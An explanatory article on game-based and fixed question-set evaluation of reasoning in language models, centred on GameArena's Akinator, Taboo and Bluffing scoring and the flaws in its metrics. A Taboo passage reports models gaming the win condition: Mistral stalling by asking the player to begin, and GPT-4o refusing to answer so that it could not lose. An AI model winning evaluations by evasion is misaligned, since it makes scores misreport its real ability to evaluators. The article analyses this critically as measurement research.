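# Games and fixed question sets as tests of deductive, abductive and inductive reasoning in language models

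## What are deduction, abduction and induction, and how are models usually tested on them?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text, which lets it answer questions and hold a conversation. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed way of scoring. Most benchmarks of reasoning are lists of questions with an answer key. Some researchers instead have models play games in which the model guesses an object by asking yes-or-no questions, works out a word from someone's description of it, or questions another player and decides whether that player is lying. *GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) matched three such games with three kinds of reasoning: deduction, abduction and induction. That pairing is still disputed, and judging it requires knowing what the three words mean and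 what the ordinary question lists already test.

### Three inferences from one bag of beans

Philosophers have distinguished deduction from induction since Aristotle. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce added abduction in the nineteenth century, as Leelawat and Griffin (2026) recount in *Watson & Holmes*. In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, an article in the *Popular Science Monthly* of August 1878, Peirce explained all three with a bag of beans. His example has a rule (every bean in this bag is white), a case (these beans came from this bag) and a result (these beans are white). Each kind of inference uses two of these statements as premises and the third as its conclusion.

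| Kind of inference | Premises | Conclusion | Can true premises lead to a false conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bean in this bag is white. These beans came from this bag. | These beans are white. | No |
| Induction | These beans came from this bag. These beans are white. | Every bean in this bag is white. | Yes |
| Abduction | Every bean in this bag is white. These beans are white. | These beans came from this bag. | Yes |

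Deduction is inference whose conclusion must be true if the premises are true. For example, if all the beans in a bag are white (the rule) and a handful came from that bag (the case), then every bean in the handful must be white.

Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule or to an unobserved case. It can be wrong, since a bag that has yielded only white beans may still have a black one at the bottom. Abduction goes from the facts at hand to the hypothesis that best explains them. Peirce imagined walking into a room with several bags in it and a handful of white beans on the table. He finds that one bag holds only white beans and infers that the handful came from it. He called this a fair guess. It is a guess because the handful could have come from somewhere else.

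Because induction and abduction can both fail, people often run them together. Peirce separated them by what the conclusion is about. An induction extends what the observer has seen to more things of the same sort. An abduction introduces something of a different sort, which the observer has not seen and which would account for what he has. When people find the remains of fish far inland and suppose that the sea once covered the place, they have seen fossils and concluded something about a sea. Peirce thought this in general a weak kind of argument, though not always. If the torn edge of an anonymous note exactly fits a scrap from a suspect's locked desk, the inference that the suspect wrote it is a strong one, and it is still an abduction. (Most of what Sherlock Holmes calls deduction is abduction in this sense.)

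In 1878 Peirce called the third kind of reasoning "hypothesis". By 1903, in the manuscript of his eighth Lowell Lecture, he was calling it "abduction" and described it as framing a hypothesis to explain observed facts. Framing a hypothesis involves more than picking one from a list, and this difference matters when testing abduction.

### What a fixed question set looks like

A fixed question set is a benchmark of questions written in advance, each with a reference answer. The model usually answers each question in one turn, and a program compares its answer with the reference answer.

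Questions that test deduction often come from exams written for people. The survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several such sets, including ReClor, which has 6,138 four-option questions in English. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) has 8,678 questions from China's civil-service exams, also with four options. One LogiQA question reads roughly as follows. David knows Jack, who is a friend of Mr. Zhang. Jack knows Ms. Lin, who is a friend of David. Everyone in this group who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone who knows Ms. Lin is from Shanghai. Who is from Shanghai and has a master's degree?

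The answer is David. He knows Jack, so he has the degree, and he knows his friend Ms. Lin, so he is from Shanghai. It follows from the premises that Jack is from Shanghai, but not whether he has the degree, and that Mr. Zhang has the degree, but not where he is from. Liu and colleagues chose deductive questions partly because a definite conclusion follows from the premises, which makes scoring straightforward. A solver who disagrees with the answer key has made a mistake, unless the question itself is flawed.

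Answer keys are harder to write for abduction. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) builds its test items from short everyday stories. Each item gives two observations, one earlier and one later, and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one item, Carl goes to a store desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe, and later leaves very frustrated. The two explanations are that the cashier was rude and that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. The answer key marks the second as correct.

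The choice has a simple form in probability. Write O1 for the earlier observation, O2 for the later one and h for an explanation. The best explanation is the h with the highest probability given both observations, and by Bayes' rule

P(h | O1, O2) is proportional to P(O2 | h, O1) × P(h | O1).

The factor P(h | O1) is how likely the explanation was, given the story's beginning. The factor P(O2 | h, O1) is how likely the ending is, given the explanation and the beginning. A shelf of corn tortillas predicts Carl's frustration much better than a rude cashier does, but only someone who keeps in mind what he came for will see this. For a frustrated shopper picked at random, a rude cashier would be the better guess.

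The story does not rule out that the cashier was rude, however. The answer key records which explanation people find more plausible. Bhagavatula and colleagues showed each item to three people, and the majority's choice matched the key 91.4 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches will be due to carelessness, but some probably reflect honest disagreement, which the David question does not allow.

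A two-option item also doesn't test whether a model can come up with an explanation, because it supplies both options. Bhagavatula and colleagues quote Peirce's remark that abduction is the only logical operation "which introduces any new ideas". They therefore set a second task in which the model writes its own explanation. This is closer to what Peirce meant in 1903, but it took more work to score because people had to read the explanations and judge whether they worked.

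The best-known tests of induction use coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the two earlier sets in its series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to find the rule that turns input into output and apply it to a new input.

A miniature item of the same type fits into a few sentences. All grids are three cells by three. In one example the input has a red cell in the top left corner, and the output has it in the top right. In another a blue cell moves from bottom left to bottom right. The test input has a green cell in the middle of the top row. If the rule is "mirror the grid from left to right", the green cell stays where it is. If the rule is "push the coloured cell to the right-hand edge", it moves to the corner. Both rules fit both examples. A careful author would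 add an example in which a cell in the middle column stays put, and that would dispose of pushing, but a solver who then settles on mirroring is still relying on three cases. (Once the solver has a rule, applying it to the test grid is deduction. Few items are pure.)

Language models did poorly on grids of this kind for years, but they no longer do. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the harder of the two sets. The system that achieved it used an open model on limited hardware without internet access.

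### Contamination, saturation and construct validity

Arguments about what a benchmark score means keep coming back to the same few terms.

*Contamination* is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn that memorised partial answers and closely related information can also spoil a result. They think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

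A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require both that the differences between the top models be too small to distinguish from statistical noise and that their scores be near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models have similar but low scores, the paper calls this stagnation, because the benchmark may still separate better models.

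*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. A model might get the David question right by reasoning or by remembering the answer, and its score is a valid measure of deduction only so far as it reflects the reasoning.

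Contamination therefore makes a benchmark less valid, but saturation does not necessarily do so. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a valid benchmark saturates, the models can do the task, and evaluators should look for a harder one.

### Reference answers, user preference and games

*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of evaluating a model. Question sets belong to the one it calls *reference-based*, in which the tasks and their answers exist before the test. The evaluator controls what the test covers, gives every model the same items and knows roughly what a run will cost. But a question set doesn't show how a model behaves over several turns, when its next move depends on what somebody has just told it, and the questions may not resemble anything that users want from a model. When a set stops being useful, someone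 has to write or collect new questions and check their answers.

*Preference-based* evaluation lets users choose the task. On Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, a visitor types any request, receives a response to it from each of two models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking. Because the requests come from people who want something, this is the closest of the three methods to ordinary use. However, the evaluator has almost no control over which ability the votes reflect. Hu and colleagues object that people tend to favour detailed, attractive responses regardless of the reasoning behind them, and that an evaluator who wants to test deduction cannot make visitors pose deductive problems. The evaluation also has no natural end, since the ranking becomes more stable the longer people vote.

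The remaining way to test models is with games, which Schlangen and colleagues illustrate with Taboo. One player, the describer, has to get the other to say "ugly" without using that word or the words "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The describer first describes it as something that is not pleasing to the eye, and the guesser tries "eyesore". The describer then explains that the word is more about a quality, and the guesser says "ugly". When language models play, a program called the Game Master gives each player the rules, passes messages between them and checks that neither cheats. Often the same model plays both roles, which is called self-play.

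In a game such as Taboo, the evaluator fixes the rules, the wording of the instructions and the secret word, much as the questions in a question set are fixed, but does not script the conversation. Nobody has to write a reference answer for each turn, because the episode (one play of the game from start to finish) succeeds if the guesser names the secret word. New material therefore takes less work to produce. A program can generate it for some games, though Taboo needs a new list of secret words and forbidden related words once the old list runs out.

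A game's outcome doesn't show why a player won or lost. According to Schlangen and colleagues, Taboo requires understanding the rules, knowing the concept well enough to describe it, avoiding certain words, decoding a clue and combining several clues. They consider this breadth a merit, and it is useful for a general picture of a model, but it makes abduction harder to measure on its own. The players may lose an episode because the guesser reasons badly, the describer gives poor clues, or a model ignores the required format.

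### Evidence that the model has to collect

The best reason to use games is that the question about David, the story about Carl and the coloured grids each provide all the evidence at the start. The solver never has to consider what else would be useful to know, and can usually assume that the evidence provided is enough.

Some benchmarks relax this format slightly. Leelawat and Griffin adapted a detective board game so that the model receives the evidence in a case a little at a time. They found that models built for step-by-step reasoning had an advantage at induction early in a case, when little evidence was available. A single question at the end of the case would not have shown this early advantage.

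The ARC series went further by making the player act to get information. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the older grids as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize made the change because, it says, information in the real world is "rarely provided passively". Leading models scored below 1 percent when the foundation published the benchmark in March 2026, but by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The case for such games therefore has to rest on what they let researchers observe rather than on models being unable to play them.

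Turning the David question into a game shows what that is. Suppose the evaluator gives the model only the four names and the two rules about who has a degree and who comes from Shanghai, and withholds who knows whom. The model can ask yes-or-no questions of an answerer who has the full list. It would be useful to ask whether David knows Jack, but asking whether Mr. Zhang is older than Ms. Lin would waste a turn. One model might reach David after two well-chosen questions and another after nine, several of which repeat what it already knew. On the examination paper, where every fact is printed above the question, both models would have chosen David.

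## How does GameArena score three party games?

GameArena keeps two sets of scores because counting only wins would rate a model that identifies David after two questions the same as one that needs nine. Outcome metrics are based on how each game ended, and process metrics are based on its individual rounds. To get the process metrics, the researchers replay each game and ask the model what it would guess at each round.

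Hu and colleagues at UC San Diego and UC Berkeley presented GameArena at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They drew on "games with a purpose", which people play for fun while producing useful data, so the model's opponent is always a person.

### The rules of the three games

Akinator is named after a web game that guesses what a visitor is thinking of. In GameArena's version, the player thinks of an object and the model has up to 20 turns to ask yes-or-no questions or make guesses. The player can answer yes, no, probably yes, probably no or don't know. A wrong guess uses a turn but does not end the game. If the model runs out of turns, the player must reveal the object, as a precaution against cheating. Players chose objects such as nail clippers, a sextant and a yoga mat. Hu and colleagues classify the game as deductive because they treat each answer as a premise, and the premises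 together lead to the object.

GameArena classes Taboo as a test of abduction. The player and the model are opponents, unlike in the cooperative game of the same name, where a describer helps a guesser. The system gives the player a word from a fixed list, and the player tries to make the model say it. The player can send at most five messages of up to 140 characters each and can't use the word itself. The model has to answer each message, work out what the word is and avoid saying it. If the model does say the word, it gets a chance to guess which word it was, and it wins if it is right. In one example the word is "eggs". The player asks about common breakfast foods, and the model offers cereal. The player then asks about foods that people scramble or fry, and the model says "eggs", which gives it the chance to guess.

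In Bluffing, the player makes a personal statement, and the model asks up to five questions before declaring it true or false. The player then tells the system whether it was true. The statements ranged from "I own two cats and a turtle" to "My skin is currently green." The game tests induction because the model draws a conclusion from several observations that may be untrue.

All three games also carry a second label, multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several pieces of information to reach an answer.

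The model gets the rules from a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. The Akinator prompt that Hu and colleagues print includes instructions to narrow the possibilities efficiently and to ask an "engaging and thought-provoking" question with a "unique twist". These aims can conflict, since a dull question such as "Is it bigger than a shoebox?" can narrow the possibilities well.

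### Replaying a game

For each round of a finished game, GameArena takes the transcript up to the end of that round and adds a new request, keeping the system prompt and model settings unchanged. In Akinator and Taboo, the model must list 5 to 16 candidates that fit what the player has said so far, ranked from most to least likely, though a very confident model may list just one. In Bluffing, the model chooses one of five verdicts: true, possibly true, unknown, possibly false or false. The model is instructed to start from a neutral position and move as evidence comes in.

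In one Akinator session, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, had to guess an electric guitar. After the player's first answer, that the object can be held in the hand, the model's list of candidates began with a ball, a coin and a ring. The electric guitar first appeared after round 4, when the player had said that the object probably needs electricity. It ranked fourth, behind an electric scooter, a power drill and a food mixer. It was missing from the next two lists, ranked first after round 7, was missing again after round 8, and was on every list from round 9. The model guessed it on turn 15 and won.

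The list generally moves toward the secret, but less steadily than the gradual narrowing Hu and colleagues describe. For example, neither the round 5 answer, that people probably use the object indoors, nor the round 8 answer, that it is not a gaming console, is evidence against a guitar.

### Do the lists record what the model was thinking?

The replay, which Hu and colleagues present as a way to uncover the model's "hidden thoughts" during play, has the model write a new list of candidates on request. Nobody had asked Gemini for candidates when it asked in round 12 whether the object was a string instrument, and it may not have had eight of them at that point in any useful sense.

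The same session gives some reason for doubt, because the replay did not always match the real game. Along with its list for round 13, the replayed model wrote a next question about whether people play the instrument by plucking the strings, but in the real game it had next asked "Is it a guitar?" After round 14, the replayed model listed an acoustic guitar ahead of an electric one, but in the real game it next guessed the electric guitar.

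This is a known difficulty with asking language models about themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that a model's explanation of a decision can be plausible yet unrelated to the computation behind it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give three reasons for doubting such explanations. A model has no access to the process that generates its output, so it writes an explanation as it writes anything else. Asking for an explanation can change the decision. And models tend to produce coherent justifications even for wrong answers. GameArena avoids the second problem by asking for the lists after the game, when the request cannot alter the moves. Any list requested during play would have become part of the conversation and probably affected the next question. The other two objections still apply.

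*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a very similar replay and shows how misleading the answers can be. The roles were reversed, so the model under test kept the secret. It received ten numbers or ten named things, chose one without saying which, and answered another model's yes-or-no questions. After each turn the researchers copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked there which item it had chosen. GPT-4o's reported choice changed at least once in every game, even with its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, set to zero. The choice changed on 43 percent of turns when the items were numbers and on 23 percent when they were named things.

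The experiment shows that a replayed model will name a past choice even when it doesn't seem to have settled on one. The comparison with GameArena is not exact, because a guesser's candidates should change as answers come in, while a secret should stay the same.

Replayed candidates can also contradict the evidence. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o regularly proposed candidates that earlier answers had ruled out, and that the problem grew as the game went on. The paper's method therefore has the model check each candidate against every previous question and answer, and discards those that fail. GameArena's request only tells the model to comply with the game history. In the guitar session, the model listed a treadmill first after round 6 and included an air hockey table after round 8, although the player's first answer was that the object can be held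 in the hand.

There is evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what a model will do next. A model answered a question, for instance whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted how it would answer a slightly different question, with and without having seen the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

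gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 0.3. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests some self-knowledge. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five predicting models.

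These were single decisions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, so the result may not carry over to a twenty-round game. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the lists as noise. A list probably shows what the model can infer from the answers so far when asked. It is much less certain that the list also explains the model's next question, and some of GameArena's metrics depend on that more than others.

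### Scores for Akinator and Taboo

The outcome metrics are simple averages. For N sessions of a game, let I be 1 for a session that the model won and 0 for one that it lost, and let r be the number of rounds in the session:

win rate = Σ I / N

average rounds = Σ r / N

If a model plays four games lasting 12, 20, 16 and 20 rounds and wins the two shorter ones, its win rate is 0.5 and its average game length is 17 rounds.

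The process metrics are calculated from the replayed lists. Hu and colleagues print fifteen of these lists for the guitar session, enough to work out every score.

| Metric | How to calculate it | Guitar session |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Lists that contain the secret, divided by all lists | 9/15 = 60 percent |
| Top-5 and top-10 recall | Lists with the secret in the first five or ten places, divided by all lists | 60 percent for both |
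| First appearance round | The first round whose list contains the secret | 4 |
| Final rank | The secret's place on the last list | 1 |
| Disparity ratio | How unevenly a question divides the previous round's list | 0.5 for the question about a bow |

The disparity ratio needs a formula. If n_yes of the objects on the list would get the answer yes and n_no would get the answer no, then

disparity ratio = |n_yes − n_no| / (number of objects on the list)

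An even split scores 0, and a question with the same answer for every object scores 1. Lower is better. After round 12, Gemini's list had eight instruments: electric guitar, violin, cello, harp, bass guitar, sitar, ukulele and mandolin. Its next question was whether people typically play the instrument with a bow. That is true of only the violin and cello, so the ratio is |2 − 6|/8 = 0.5. The previous question, about string instruments, had split a list of eight into one and seven, for a ratio of 0.75.

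This metric depends more than the others on the lists being a true record. The question comes from the real game but the list comes from the replay, so if the model was choosing between other candidates when it asked the question, we can infer little about the question from a poor ratio. Recall depends less on the lists' accuracy, since it only requires that the model can produce the secret from the evidence so far.

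Hu and colleagues use recall and disparity to measure multi-hop reasoning, and first appearance and final rank to measure deduction in Akinator and abduction in Taboo. But recall and first appearance come from the same lists, so a model that improves on one will usually improve on the other. If the guitar had first appeared in round 9, it would have been on seven lists instead of nine, and recall would have fallen to 47 percent.

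Recall also depends on what counts as a match for the secret word. In a Taboo session with Meta's Llama, the word was "Samoa". The player asked about islands near Australia, then about an island near New Zealand beginning with S, then about the ethnic group with the highest obesity rate. The model's last replayed list began with "Samoan" and included "Samoan Islander", but not "Samoa". Recall for this session is zero with strict matching and one list in three with lenient matching.

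### Scores for Bluffing

For Bluffing, Hu and colleagues number the five verdicts from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The distance from the truth in a given round is D = |j − g|, where j is the number of that round's verdict and g is the number of the correct verdict, which is 1 or 5.

GameArena's worked example is a session with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which the player said, "I am a teacher at a middle school." The player claimed to enjoy teaching pre-calculus, which American pupils usually meet in high school. The replayed model's answers expressed suspicion at first, then more trust as the player described pop quizzes and free tutoring after school. Suppose the statement was true, so g = 1.

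| Round | Verdict | j | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possibly false | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Possibly false | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Possibly true | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Possibly true | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | True | 1 | 0 |

Only the last verdict is correct, so recall is 1/5 and the first appearance round is 5. The final rank in Bluffing is the last value of D, which is 0 in this example.

The hopping penalty is the average size of the step from one verdict to the next:

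hopping penalty = Σ |j_(i+1) − j_i| / (N − 1)

where N is the number of rounds. The steps in this session are 0, 2, 0 and 1, so the penalty is 3/4, or 0.75. Lower is supposed to be better, because steady verdicts suggest consistent progress. Yet 0.75 is worse than the average of any model in the experiment, and this is the session that Hu and colleagues chose to illustrate good reasoning. A model that answers "unknown" five times gets a perfect 0. The penalty makes no distinction between changing one's mind for a good reason and dithering.

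Spearman's coefficient should make up for this, as it measures whether the verdicts approach the truth. It compares two rankings and runs from −1, when one is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are the same. Here one ranking is the order of the rounds and the other is the order of the distances. A negative value is good, because it means that the distance shrank as the game went on. When there are no ties the formula is

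ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (N(N² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of round i.

The formula in the GameArena paper has a mistake. It uses the round number minus the distance, i − D_i, instead of the difference between two ranks. D_i runs from 0 to 4, whereas the five rounds should be ranked from 1 to 5, with shorter distances getting lower ranks. For the teacher, the differences are −2, −1, 2, 3 and 5, and their squares add up to 43. The result is 1 − 258/120 = −1.15, which is below the lowest possible correlation of −1.

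The correct calculation first ranks the distances, giving tied rounds the average of their places, which produces 4.5, 4.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The correlation between these ranks and the round numbers is −0.95, which fits a session that moved steadily towards the truth. Hu and colleagues report averages between −0.39 and 0.26, so their software may have used the correct version and the mistake may be only in the paper.

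Even the correct version of the coefficient is undefined for the best possible session. If a model identifies a lie in the first round and never changes its answer, its distances are all 0, which leaves nothing to rank.

### What five models of 2024 scored

Hu and colleagues collected 2,240 sessions over ten weeks between July and September 2024. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. As of late 2026, several generations of models have succeeded these five, so their scores are now useful mainly for showing how the metrics behave.

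Each session randomly paired a game with a model and one of five system prompts. The researchers produced the prompts with DSPy, a tool that generates and tests prompts automatically. For each game, the five models took turns as judge, and DSPy searched for the prompt that led to the questions and answers each judge rated best. This gave five prompts per game. It keeps the results from depending on one person's wording, but the search optimized prompts for a judge's approval rather than for winning.

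The outcome scores are averages over the five prompts.

| Model | Akinator win rate | Akinator rounds | Taboo win rate | Taboo rounds | Bluffing win rate | Bluffing rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 | 16.61 | 0.61 | 3.36 | 0.67 | 6.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 16.36 | 0.67 | 3.19 | 0.58 | 5.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 16.57 | 0.61 | 3.74 | 0.60 | 5.96 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.44 | 17.15 | 0.62 | 3.08 | 0.44 | 5.90 |
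| Mistral Large 2 | 0.02 | 19.99 | 0.66 | 3.43 | 0.00 | 6.00 |

Claude won most often at Akinator and Bluffing, but win rates varied considerably with the prompt. Their standard deviation across prompts was above 0.1 in eleven of the fifteen model-game pairs.

The average number of rounds in Akinator depends on both how often a model wins and how quickly, because a lost game runs to the round limit. If every lost game took 20 rounds, Claude's wins averaged about 14 rounds and GPT-4o's between 12 and 13, so GPT-4o won less often but faster.

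The replayed lists gave these scores for Akinator and Taboo.

| Model | Akinator recall (%) | Akinator first appearance | Akinator final rank | Akinator disparity | Taboo recall (%) | Taboo first appearance | Taboo final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.83 | 11.63 | 5.31 | 0.57 | 68.85 | 1.56 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o | 20.32 | 11.96 | 6.64 | 0.55 | 55.78 | 2.47 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.79 | 12.12 | 5.44 | 0.58 | 55.57 | 2.55 | 2.44 |
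| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.90 | 14.67 | 9.88 | 0.60 | 71.22 | 1.98 | 4.04 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 6.46 | 18.07 | 7.11 | 0.62 | 66.30 | 2.05 | 4.89 |

Claude's recall of 28 percent in Akinator is not far below what a perfect player could be sure of under simple assumptions, because each list holds at most 16 objects. If all objects were equally likely and a perfect player halved the field with every question, finishing after 16, the field would shrink to 16 objects only after question 12. The secret object would then be certain to appear on five of the sixteen lists, or 31 percent. However, real players favour common objects, which makes the task easier than this.

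The disparity ratios hardly differ. They must be fractions, although the paper's table marks them as percentages, because 0.57 percent would mean that nearly every question split its list exactly in half. A ratio of 0.57 corresponds to splitting 14 objects into 11 and 3, which yields about three-quarters of a bit of information, compared with one bit for an even split. Mistral's questions split its lists almost as evenly as Claude's did, but Mistral won only 2 percent of its games.

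In the paper's Taboo results, Gemini's top-10 recall (56.31 percent) is higher than its overall recall (55.57 percent). That can't be right for a single set of sessions, because any list with the secret in its first ten places also counts toward overall recall. The difference is small, and perhaps the two figures come from slightly different sets of sessions.

In Bluffing the replays gave the following.

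| Model | First appearance | Recall (%) | Final rank | Hopping penalty | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.46 | 14.12 | 1.47 | 0.20 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 7.64 | 2.06 | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.50 | 9.05 | 1.62 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.00 | 19.05 | 2.57 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Large 2 | none | 0.00 | 1.53 | 0.27 | −0.20 |

Llama has the best recall and the worst final rank. It gave definite verdicts more often than the others, so it was completely right or completely wrong more often. Its positive Spearman coefficient means that its verdicts tended to move away from the truth as it got more information. A model that answered "unknown" in every round would always be at distance 2 and would beat both Llama and GPT-4o on final rank.

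GPT-4o's row also suggests that replays don't always reproduce the original play. If each session has five verdicts and 7.64 percent of all verdicts are correct, at most 38 percent of sessions can contain a correct one (46 percent if there is an extra verdict before the first question). But GPT-4o won 58 percent of its real games, and to win it had to correctly declare the statement true or false. So in a fair number of sessions it gave the player a correct verdict and then only wrong or hedged ones in the replay, which, unlike the game, offers "possibly true" and "possibly false" as options.

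GPT-4o's average first appearance, round 3, therefore covers only the minority of sessions in which a correct verdict ever appeared. The average would be higher if the researchers had counted the other sessions as late appearances. Leaving them out makes a model that succeeds only on easy statements look better than it is.

### What the scores pick up besides reasoning

Mistral's win rate in Bluffing was 0.00, though random guessing would be right about half the time. Hu and colleagues explain that in many games Mistral gave no final verdict within the limit, which rules out a win, so the score doesn't necessarily show that Mistral can't detect lies. The Bluffing prompt they print makes missing verdicts more likely because it instructs the model to make its final judgement only if it is "sufficiently confident", and a model that never reaches that threshold can lose every game while following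 the instruction.

The replays suggest that Mistral had some ability to detect who was lying. Its last verdict was on average 1.53 steps from the truth, second only to Claude's 1.47. Its recall was zero because it never chose a plain "true" or "false", but its hedged verdicts leaned toward the right answer more often than not. Hu and colleagues still rank it last overall for the Bluffing replays. The zero recall is good evidence that Mistral avoided definite verdicts, which matters to anyone who wants to use it, but we can infer very little about induction from it.

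To separate the two, an evaluator can change the harness (the software and prompts that explain the game to the model, pass on its moves and keep score) and see whether the result changes. *lmgame-Bench*, which the same group presented in 2026, does this with six video games and 13 models. Its harness has perception, memory and reasoning modules that the evaluator can switch on and off.

The number of rounds in Bluffing does not distinguish strong models from weak ones. Under the rules, the model should judge the statement in as few rounds as possible. But the printed prompt discourages a verdict before the model has asked all five questions, although a later line allows an early one if the model is confident. Nearly every session therefore had five questions and a sixth round for the verdict, and all the averages are between 5.90 and 6.00. Claude, which won the most games, and Mistral, which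 won none, both averaged 6.00.

The problem with scoring Taboo by wins is that the model can win without having any idea what the word is. The player has five messages to make the model say the word, and the model wins if it never does. In one session with Mistral, the player explained that the thing "originates from the field" and that its main ingredient grows in one. The model asked whether people cook with this ingredient, and the player said yes. The model then told the player to begin the game. The player protested, but the model again asked for a first question, and after the fifth message the system recorded a win for the model.

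GPT-4o avoided losing more deliberately. One player got it to name Rivendell, the home of the elves in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the Rick James song "Super Freak", then asked it to join the second half of one to the second half of the other. GPT-4o declined, saying it had to be careful not to fall into a trap. It declined again when the player offered a rhyme, and after a third refusal the player had used all five messages. The prompt also encourages this caution, because it includes a warning against any word that might lose the game.

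Even a win with a correct guess may require little abduction. In the games about eggs and Samoa, the model had already said the word. In the Samoa game, the player also told the model that the word was in its previous reply, so the model only had to pick the most likely word from a few sentences.

The results are consistent with these rules. GPT-4o had the highest win rate in Taboo, 0.67, although the secret word was on only 56 percent of its lists. Claude tied for the lowest, 0.61, although it usually had the secret word first or second on its final list. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that winning at Taboo does not directly measure how well a model forms hypotheses about the word, and that a model can win by refusing to answer. Their claim to measure abduction in this game depends entirely on the replayed lists.

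## What does twenty questions measure?

The win rate in twenty questions is easier to trust than the win rate in GameArena's Taboo, because a model can win Taboo without knowing the word but has to name the secret to win twenty questions. It still mixes several abilities, though. The guesser has to choose useful questions, keep track of the answers, know enough about the world to see what they imply, and eventually commit to a guess. A serious weakness in any of these can lose the game. Later studies have therefore tried to score the questions separately from the result, mostly with two quantities from information theory.

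### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about the secret. If the candidates have probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = − Σ p_i log2 p_i

When N candidates are equally likely, the entropy is log2 N bits, which is roughly the number of times one would have to halve the list to reach a single candidate. For forty equally likely cities, it is log2 40 ≈ 5.32 bits. Five yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 32 cities and six can distinguish up to 64, so six well-chosen questions are always enough for forty.

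Information gain is the fall in entropy that a question and its answer bring. Suppose the true answer to a question is yes for 31 of the forty cities and no for the other nine, a split of about 78 to 22 percent. After a yes, 31 cities remain and the gain is log2(40/31) = 0.37 bits. After a no, nine remain and the gain is log2(40/9) = 2.15 bits. The figure for the answer that actually comes is the *realised gain*. The *expected gain* is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is:

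(31/40) × 0.37 + (9/40) × 2.15 = 0.77 bits

A question that splits the candidates evenly gives one bit of information whatever the answer, and no yes-or-no question has a higher expected gain. The uneven question above has a disparity ratio of 0.55, the same as GPT-4o's average in GameArena's Akinator. Questions like it are less wasteful than they look, since about seven of them would give as much information, on average, as 5.32 even splits.

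A question's expected and realised gain can differ greatly. "Is it Tokyo?" has an expected gain of only 0.17 bits as an opening question, because the answer will nearly always be no. If the secret is Tokyo, the realised gain is the full 5.32 bits. Expected gain depends only on what the guesser could know when asking the question, while realised gain also depends on luck.

Realised gains also add up to the total fall in entropy, so every guesser who gets from forty cities to one gains 5.32 bits, whether it takes six questions or twenty-six. Only the average gain per question differs, and in games that end in success it provides little information beyond the number of questions asked.

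A question's expected gain depends on the state of the game when it is asked. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) gives examples from a version of Battleship in which the player can ask about the hidden ships. "Is there a ship in row A?" had an expected gain of 0.00, and "Does row F contain any part of a ship?" had 0.53. Apart from the row, these are the same question. The first must have been asked when its answer was no longer in doubt.

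None of the printed examples exceeds 0.53, which is what an even split brings if one answer in ten is wrong, so the calculation probably allows for an unreliable answerer. That takes a more general formula:

expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | secret)

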